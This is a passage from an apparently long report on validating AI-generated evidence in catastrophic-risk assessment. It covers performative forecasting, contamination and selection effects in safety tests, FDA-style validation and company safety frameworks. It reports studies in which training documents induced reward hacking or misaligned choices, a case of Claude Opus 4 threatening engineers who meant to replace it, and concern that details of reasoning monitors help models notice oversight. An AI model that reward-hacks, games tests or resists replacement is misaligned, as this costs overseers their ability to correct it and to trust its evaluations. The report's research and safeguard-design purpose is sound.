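Changing the scoring rule doesn't fully solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate. For yes-or-no questions where forecasts have limited influence, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, but they can't do this for questions with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative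 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and adds audits to the model, such as a subpoena for a financial institution's documents. The bots in forecasting tournaments have little chance to learn this kind of manipulation because their forecasts hardly affect elections or petrol prices, but a system that advised governments directly would have more opportunity to learn it.

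### Forecasts for each level of precaution

An assessor can avoid most of the problem by giving a separate risk for each level of precaution. In the first example, that would be 20 per cent with no precautions, 10 per cent with half the programme and zero with all of it. Publication changes which precautions people take but not how well each one works, so all three figures remain true. The minister can also see what would happen if the programme ended.

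Only one of the three conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other two directly. The assessor may be able to compare countries that took different precautions, allowing for other differences between them. The method also fails if publication affects the risk in another way, such as by alerting attackers to a weakness they had not noticed.

Current AI risk models mostly leave out people's reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe them as snapshots, typically of one attack against defenders whose behaviour the modeller has assumed. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so to include reactions the modeller has to add separate steps for successive periods or a rule for how defenders respond. Both require more estimates, usually with little evidence to support them. It is simpler to keep the model static and replace it often, but each version then needs a date and a record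 of the precautions in force at the time. Without these, a later reader cannot tell whether a lower figure reflects new evidence or a response to the old figure.

For small, recurring hazards, an experiment could measure how publishing an assessment changes the risk. For example, an assessor could forecast attacks on 200 similar software products and send the forecasts to the makers of 100 chosen at random. If attackers then succeeded against 5 of those products and 15 of the others, the warnings probably helped. Nobody can run this experiment on human extinction, so the closest substitute is to ask forecasters for two sealed estimates, one assuming the assessment is published and one assuming it is not.

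### Risk scenarios as training data

An assessment of AI risk can also change that risk by becoming training data. The web contains many scenarios in which AI systems deceive or overpower people, and AI systems now write such scenarios too. A model trained on them might learn that AIs behave this way. In a 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the researcher Alex Turner proposed this hypothesis and asked for experiments to test it. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, warned that publishing descriptions of AI threats could make AI systems more likely to carry them out.

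The post was a response to an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating. They trained Claude on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described Claude as constantly reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Claude cheated more on a tempting task after training on the first set than after training on the second. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

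In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which they controlled nearly all of the training. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used ordinary web text for one version and text filtered to remove most discussion of AI for another. For two more, they used ordinary text plus about 1 per cent AI-written documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one of these versions and well in those for the other.

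Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. Tice and colleagues based the documents on one group of questions and wrote none for the second group, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of bad choices before any safety training.

| Training text | Questions used to write the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
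| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices by 6 percentage points, to 51 per cent, on the questions they were based on and had no effect on the others. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time, so the rise may reflect more random choices rather than a greater tendency to misbehave. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one on both groups of questions, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as the alarming kind.

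Tice and colleagues next put the models through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. The version trained on good examples kept its advantage. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. The version trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout its earlier training now did better than the ordinary one. But when such documents were added only near the end of that earlier training, some of the harm lasted.

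### Whether the effect reaches frontier models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same documents, about 340 million tokens, before teaching it to reason. On the original multiple-choice questions, the good and bad documents still had opposite effects, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, there was no consistent difference between the models trained on good and bad documents, and both did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. When the models worked as agents, all three behaved about equally well on average.

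OpenAI's researchers suggest that any discussion of misbehaviour, good or bad, may help a model learn what to avoid. They also warn that the documents might have made the models better at noticing tests. They left out safety training and used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues, so the result doesn't rule out an effect under other conditions.

Other recent findings are just as mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, some of which found that the benefits of such documents survived later training, while others found that they faded or weakened under pressure. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives one possible reason. Its documents convinced a model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, and the model defended this belief in debate, but it still became more generally misaligned once it learned to cheat. Putting the same message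 in the prompts during training prevented this. A model's statements after reading a document are therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

The AI Futures Project has an interest in the answer, since Tice and colleagues drew test questions from its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining text does. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, nearly every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. A reader replied that a model might still revert to imitating characters from its pretraining text in situations that post-training did not cover. This possibility is more worrying for catastrophic risk, because a real crisis may be such a situation.

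Anthropic takes the influence of training text more seriously. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. This is the company's explanation of one behaviour in one model, and the controlled experiments so far neither confirm it nor rule it out.

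A single risk assessment in a training set is very unlikely to matter. It would take 100,000 reports of 50,000 tokens each to make up 1 per cent of a training set of 500 billion tokens, and frontier developers may use much larger sets. But AI systems could easily write that much. Language models wrote all of the nearly 15 million synthetic documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Someone who generates scenarios in bulk should therefore not put them all on the open web.

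Developers can test for this loop by training two models on data that differ only in whether they include the risk documents, then comparing the models on realistic tasks. If the documents do harm, developers can filter them out. A date and a recognisable label on every published assessment would make filtering easier. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than filtering. They would still consider removing detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because those could help a model work out when someone is watching. An assessor could reasonably keep such details in a restricted annex and publish the rest.

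### When test scores stop tracking risk

Test questions can get into training data in the same way. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was little significant contamination, and its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on the risks of contamination or "Goodharting". By August, Claude's review of the next risk report had pointed out that some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

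Goodharting refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that performative prediction is more than a new name for this law, since a forecast can change the world without anyone trying to improve a score. But safety thresholds are a clear case of Goodhart's law, because a developer may have to delay releasing a model that scores on the wrong side of one.

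A leaked test of dangerous knowledge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the company may take precautions it doesn't need, while a leaked alignment test makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 per cent of situations and the company's limit is 5 per cent. The test has 200 scenarios, and the model has learned the right response to 60 of them from the leak. It will misbehave in about 8 of the other 140, so its measured rate will be about 4 per cent and it will pass the test.

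A developer can get the same result without any leak. Suppose it trains ten versions of the model, all with a true rate of 6 per cent, tests each on 200 scenarios and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. Luck alone will usually make that rate about 3.5 per cent. The developer has broken no rule and may believe that it chose the safest version. A fresh test of that version would give a rate of about 6 per cent.

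Developers routinely optimise for tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues used web text from a public collection whose makers had tuned it heavily on several benchmarks, including PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the final model's PIQA score from 66 to 55 per cent. They think such losses may partly reflect a move away from text chosen to raise scores on those tests. They could not afford to repeat the training to measure how much scores vary by chance.

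A test can also stop tracking risk because models have become too capable for it. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations of automated research have begun to saturate, so they no longer register improvements. If a model scores 98 per cent and its much more capable successor scores 99, the scores give almost no indication of how much the danger has grown.

The best check is to write new questions after the model's training has finished and compare its scores on the old and new ones. In the leak example, the model would misbehave in about 6 per cent of the new scenarios and none of the 60 leaked ones. If it had not seen those 60, it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding misbehaviour in all of them. The new questions also need to differ in kind from the old ones. Good examples lowered misbehaviour on Tice and colleagues' held-out questions,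 which had the same format as the rest, but made no consistent difference in OpenAI's more realistic tests.

OpenAI's tests also included coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, so a developer cannot raise the pass rate by making the model better at programming.

An outside body could break the loop by keeping secret the questions used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would run them once on the version the developer intends to release and then retire them. Even a secret test becomes less reliable if the developer learns the score and tries again, because each attempt is another chance to find a version that gets a favorable score by luck. Publishing the test's date and version with each score would show readers how long developers had been able to prepare for it.

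### Risks that nobody studies

AI estimates could also affect the evidence by influencing which risks people study. Perdomo and colleagues mention crime forecasts, which influence where police go and may deter crime there. The forecasts also affect where officers are present to record crime. Similarly, AI estimates of catastrophic risk could influence which risks receive research money, and therefore what evidence is collected, though so far this concern is mostly theoretical.

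Suppose two hazards, A and B, are equally likely, but a language model puts A at 1 per cent a year and B at 0.1 per cent. A research funder divides its budget in proportion, so A gets ten-elevenths of the money. If spending the whole budget on either hazard would reveal 20 warning signs a year, researchers will find about 18 for A and 2 for B. This is close to the model's ten-to-one ratio, so the evidence will seem to support its estimate. A later model that learns from the published studies will probably repeat the estimate.

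If the first model had rated B three times as likely as A, researchers would have found three times as many warning signs for B as for A, and the estimate would have seemed confirmed. In this example the same is true of any starting estimate, so the fact that an estimate has held up for years is no evidence that it is right.

The loop is easy to spot if the funder records how much effort went into each search. Dividing the number of warning signs by the hazard's share of the budget gives 20 for both hazards. But if the funder ignores every hazard below 0.5 per cent, B gets no money and the ratio can't be calculated. Jackson and colleagues describe a related problem in AI risk assessment, where analysts who estimate numbers separately from scenarios tend to quantify what they have data on instead of what matters most to the outcome.

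The funder could break the loop by choosing some research without using the estimate. If it set aside a fifth of its budget and split it equally between A and B, that money would reveal about 10 warning signs for each over five years, whereas the result would be nearer 10 and 1 if A really were ten times as likely to produce them. With hundreds of hazards, the funder could choose some by lottery and prioritize others whose estimates differ between models. The lottery should also include hazards that every model rates as low risk, because those estimates may all come from the same few papers.

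The assessor should also publish how much research is behind each figure, because an estimate of 0.1 per cent is a reason to spend money elsewhere if it follows ten years of research, but a reason to study the hazard if nobody has done so.

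## What validation each use requires

Tests that use planted cases, seed questions or human-labelled samples take expert time, so no assessor can run every test on every AI-generated input. Engineers and drug regulators have the same problem with computer models. They require more evidence for a model when a decision depends more on its output and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

### Model influence and the consequence of error

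The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built this principle into V&V 40, its verification and validation standard for computer models of medical devices. The society wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the forces on an artificial hip.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the standard's main ideas to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. A company first defines the question, then the AI model's exact role in answering it. The FDA calls this role the context of use. The company then assesses the risk of relying on the model, plans and runs suitable tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

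The risk of relying on a model depends on the model's influence, which is the weight of its output relative to other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks images of every vial of an injectable drug to see how full each one is. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. This lowers the AI system's influence, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

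The FDA judges the consequence of an error without regard to how the company uses the model, so a company can't reduce it by promising to treat the output with caution. If a wrong decision could lead to a catastrophe, the consequence is always high, and the assessor can only change how much the model influences the decision. Reducing that influence takes separate evidence, like the measured vials. A manager who reads the model's estimate and signs off on it adds very little, especially if the estimate has anchored their own opinion. When people work with a model, the FDA recommends testing how well they perform together.

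The guidance is a non-binding draft. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting finalisation, and the FDA's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, also calls it a draft. In its announcement, the FDA (2025) described the approach as consistent with how its staff already reviewed applications, and it had seen more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles. According to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), the principles are voluntary and include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use.

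A drug company can count adverse reactions among patients the model classified as low-risk, and the FDA expects it to compare predictions with observations like these. Assessors of extinction risk have no such observations. Some uses of AI output may therefore never be validated, however much assessors spend on tests, and assessors have to be willing to reject those uses.

Nuclear engineers also use fixed guarantees, which make them less dependent on uncertain estimates. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against intolerable events. For instance, a regulator might require a reactor to shut down safely after a particular pipe breaks, however unlikely the break. AI developers can rarely guarantee how a model will behave, because nobody designs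 its internal workings by hand, but they can sometimes guarantee facts about its surroundings. A test machine with no network hardware cannot attack an outside company over the internet, so there is no need for a simulated expert to estimate the frequency of such attacks.

### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a company will release a new AI system only if doing so raises the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $10 billion by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The company needs to know whether the release would stay within that limit.

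The company already has historical data, which suggest 10 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, so the present risk is about 0.2 per cent a year. Trials of individual steps suggest that the new system would raise each attempt's chance of success by a quarter, to 1 in 4,000. Nobody has data on how many groups would try once they had the system, so the company plans to ask a panel of simulated experts. The panel's context of use is estimating that number.

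Before running the panel, the company can work out how large an error would matter. The release reaches the limit at 16 attempts a year:

16 / 4,000 − 10 / 5,000 = 0.004 − 0.002 = 0.002

The release is permitted if the panel's estimate is 16 or lower and forbidden if it is higher. The panel therefore has a high influence on the decision, and a mistake would have serious consequences, so this use falls in the FDA's highest category of model risk. There is also good reason to expect a large error, because the simulated panels that Lorenz and Fritz ran on two base models produced estimates of a similar quantity that differed more than sixfold.

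A test plan for such a use might have three parts, which the company would write down before it saw any estimate.

- The panel answers 20 seed questions about how quickly attackers took up earlier hacking tools, with answers that became public only after the base models' training data ended. Its 90 per cent ranges must contain the true answer at least 16 times.
- Three base models from different developers each estimate the number of attempts, and all three must give 16 or fewer.
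- Six human specialists estimate the same number before they see the panel's answer, and their median must also be 16 or lower.

The pass mark of 16 out of 20 separates good ranges from bad ones fairly well. If the questions are independent, a panel whose ranges contain the truth 90 per cent of the time has about a 96 per cent chance of passing, while a panel whose ranges contain it only 60 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance.

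The FDA recommends using test data that are independent of the training data and explaining how the test data apply to the intended use. The seed questions meet the first recommendation more easily than the second, because the spread of ordinary hacking tools may be a poor guide to the spread of a much stronger AI system.

Suppose the panel's ranges contain the true answer to only 13 of the 20 questions, or 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41 to 85 per cent. The three base models' estimates are 14, 19 and 60 attempts, and the specialists' median is 20. The company's report should include all of these results, because giving only the estimate of 14 would make the release look safe. It should also include any departure from the plan, such as staff replacing a seed question because its answer had leaked early.

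The panel has failed, and the FDA lists five possible responses to a failure. The company could add other evidence so that the panel matters less, but it couldn't release the system under the specialists' median of 20 either. It could test more rigorously or supply more data. It could add controls, such as releasing the system only to vetted customers, which might reduce the number of attempts. It could change the method and ask for evidence that attempts would stay below 16, rather than a best guess. Or it could use the panel only for something less demanding, such as suggesting which number most needs research.

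### The most that each input can support

The table applies the same reasoning to all six kinds of AI-generated input. The limits in the last column are judgements based on current evidence, and no standard sets them.

| Input | Best available test | Evidence it yields | What stays untested | Greatest weight it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Specialists write their own list first, then check the model's entries for impossible steps | The share of valid entries and a rough minimum for hazards that both lists missed | Hazards that nobody has written about | A source of additions to a human list, but not proof that the list is complete |
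| Search results | An outsider plants known cases, and staff read samples of the unflagged records most likely to contain others | Recall on cases of a known kind | Records that the search never collected, and unfamiliar kinds of case | Full weight for a case that a person has confirmed. A search that finds nothing counts only as far as its measured recall allows |
| Forecasts | Live scoring on hundreds or thousands of independent rare events, with consistency checks | Whether small probabilities are accurate where past frequencies exist | Unprecedented events and forecasts over decades | Comparable to good human forecasters for events within months, but one opinion among several for extinction |
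| Simulated expert estimates | Seed questions with new answers, several base models, and human experts who independently answer a sample | Accuracy and width of ranges on similar questions | Quantities that nobody measures, such as how many people would attempt an attack | Minor factors and research priorities, but not a number that decides alone whether a risk is acceptable |
| Scores from AI judges | People label a random sample of transcripts from the model under test | A corrected rate with a confidence interval | Whether the test measures the right thing, and whether the model recognised it as a test | The main measurement of a rate, if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold |
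| Reviews | Experimenters plant serious errors in drafts and count how many the model approves | How often an unsound draft gets a favourable review | Faults that the reviewer shares or conceals, and gaps in the records | Full weight for a criticism that someone has confirmed, but very little for general approval |

For search results, as for reviews, a specific finding that someone has confirmed can be much stronger evidence than an assurance that nothing is wrong. At least one company seems to have relied on an AI drafting tool for such an assurance. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used the tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), investigators found gaps in how the company had validated its manufacturing process. Its representatives allegedly said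 they had not known of the requirements because the tool had not flagged them.

The assessor should also consider the combined influence of inputs from the same base model. If one model proposes the scenarios, searches the records, estimates the probabilities and reviews the draft, each contribution may look modest, but hardly anything in the conclusion is independent of that model. The assessor can check this by removing everything the model supplied and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports the decision. If it doesn't, the model's influence is high, even if each input was rated low on its own.

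Validating a method for one use also provides little evidence that it is valid for another. The FDA keeps a database of new test methods that have appeared in its past drug reviews. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports the agency's warning that listing a method there does not mean general approval, since the conclusion may depend on the product and the question. Likewise, if a simulated panel predicts benchmark scores well, that is some reason to trust it for that task but little reason to trust it for others.

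### What laws and company frameworks require

Rules for the most advanced AI systems now require risk assessments, but they are much less specific than the FDA about evidence. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this term and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

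California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from systems they use only internally. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as one is legally unclear. The fines give developers a reason to follow their frameworks but also to write them vaguely. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents.

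Jackson and colleagues find that the EU and Californian rules largely leave assessment methods undefined. The rules would therefore give a developer that relied on simulated experts little help in deciding how much evidence it needed to support its estimates.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

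On risk modelling, Meta scored 41 per cent, xAI 31 per cent, and the others between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta described a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wanted to prevent, and xAI published the main steps of some scenarios. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios or described a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Anthropic stood out for mentioning outside validation of its threat models, but only in audits of its security, not for its main categories of risk.

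No company stated the greatest risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. Without a limit, nobody can say how accurate an AI-generated estimate needs to be, which makes the estimate hard to validate. In the release example, the company knew that an error of a few attempts would matter because it had set a limit of 0.2 percentage points.

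Most of the frameworks also lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate, so developers might change nothing even if a model failed a well-run test.

These grades measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They describe their criteria as an aspiration rather than a description of what the industry can do now. All of them worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, one of the 12 they graded, and develops the kind of risk model that the criteria reward. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the grades.

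### What to record

An outsider can check an AI-generated input only if the assessor has kept enough detail to repeat the work and to show what was left out. For each input, the record should contain:

- the exact model version, the date and the settings, including whether the model could search the web
- every prompt, persona and briefing document in full, since ambiguous wording can mislead a whole panel, as the ransom question did
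- the output of every run, including refusals and failures, before any averaging, capping or other adjustment
- everything the assessor excluded, with the reason and whether the assessor had already seen the result
- every change that a person made, next to the original output
- the test plan with its date, and any departures from it.

Reporting every run matters most when the assessor had many choices. Three base models, three wordings of the question and two ways of averaging give 18 possible answers. If a company reports that the panel expected 14 attempts, a reader needs to know whether the other 17 answers were also below the limit of 16.

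Written outputs may also outlast the model that produced them. If a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run the same prompts on it again. Assessors can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which is a reason to include at least one in any panel.

Jackson and colleagues would also record the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, the evidence for them, and the modellers' confidence. If a new attack then shows that an assumption was wrong, the people maintaining the model can find every number that depends on it. Most participants at their workshop thought the model should be updated after events like this or the release of a much more capable AI system, not only on a fixed timetable. Similarly, under the FDA's approach, a company may have to repeat some tests when an AI model changes, depending on how much the change affects performance.

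### Who should do the checking

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Some participants at the workshop proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers produce at least a baseline model, because they know their systems best, and outsiders then challenge it with their own information.

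The auditor's independence needs some protection. Jackson and colleagues report that an organisation should not help a developer and later audit the same work, because it would be judging its own work. They also list random assignment of auditors as a subject for research. A developer that can choose among ten qualified auditors has an obvious reason to pick the most lenient, and random assignment would prevent that.

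Secrecy limits what any auditor can tell the public. A detailed risk model may show an attacker which step of an attack is easiest, and publishing seed questions with their answers would let future models learn them. The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which different people see different amounts. In the release example, everyone could see the question, the limit, the test results and the number of runs. Auditors could also see the prompts and outputs, and a government body with security clearance could see the estimates for each step of the attack. Participants thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which tend to be more sensitive.

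Tiers do not remove the need for trust, as the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic's automated research showed. An auditor can at least state which conclusions depend on hidden material and whether the developer refused any request for access. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

Developers may also hide problems because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity if they disclose a danger before fixing it. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists partly because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A similar body could collect reports of failures in AI-generated inputs, such as searches that missed an incident, so that other assessors could test for them.

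### Is there time for all this?

One objection is that AI development moves too fast for such checks. A Delphi study with human experts takes months. By the time an assessor had validated a simulated panel, both the base models and the system under assessment might be out of date. Participants at the workshop worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation both have too few resources to keep up. Heavy requirements could also make assessments worse if people responded by replacing explicit estimates with impressions that nobody can check.

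Most of the validation effort should go where the model has the most influence. The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model and much more about a high-risk one. It takes a similar view of alternatives to animal testing. National Law Review reports that under draft guidance from March 2026, a method without formal validation can contribute to the weight of evidence if it suits its purpose. By the same reasoning, a team that wants a few extra hazards to discuss at a workshop can use a model's list after an hour of checking.

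A simulated panel can answer within minutes, so an assessor with a bank of unpublished seed questions could test a new base model on the day of its release. Only the human work is slow, and sensitivity analysis can reduce it. The assessor varies each number in the risk model across its plausible range to see which ones could change the decision. If only 4 of 50 could, human experts can concentrate on those 4.

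The other 46 still need some checking as a group, because small errors multiply. If ten factors are each 10 per cent higher than estimated, their product is about 2.6 times the estimated product, even though none of the ten errors would have changed the decision alone. The assessor can test for this by shifting all 46 in the unfavourable direction at once.

Scaling the checks to the risk does not lighten them when a single AI-generated number decides whether to release a dangerous system, because that use has the strictest requirements. The company then has to wait for the specialists, find other evidence or limit the release in the meantime. Describing the number's influence as low would be easier than any of these, so the company will be tempted to do that instead. The FDA strongly encourages drug companies to discuss their risk rating with its staff early on, and an AI developer could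 likewise agree on the rating with its auditor before anyone runs the panel.
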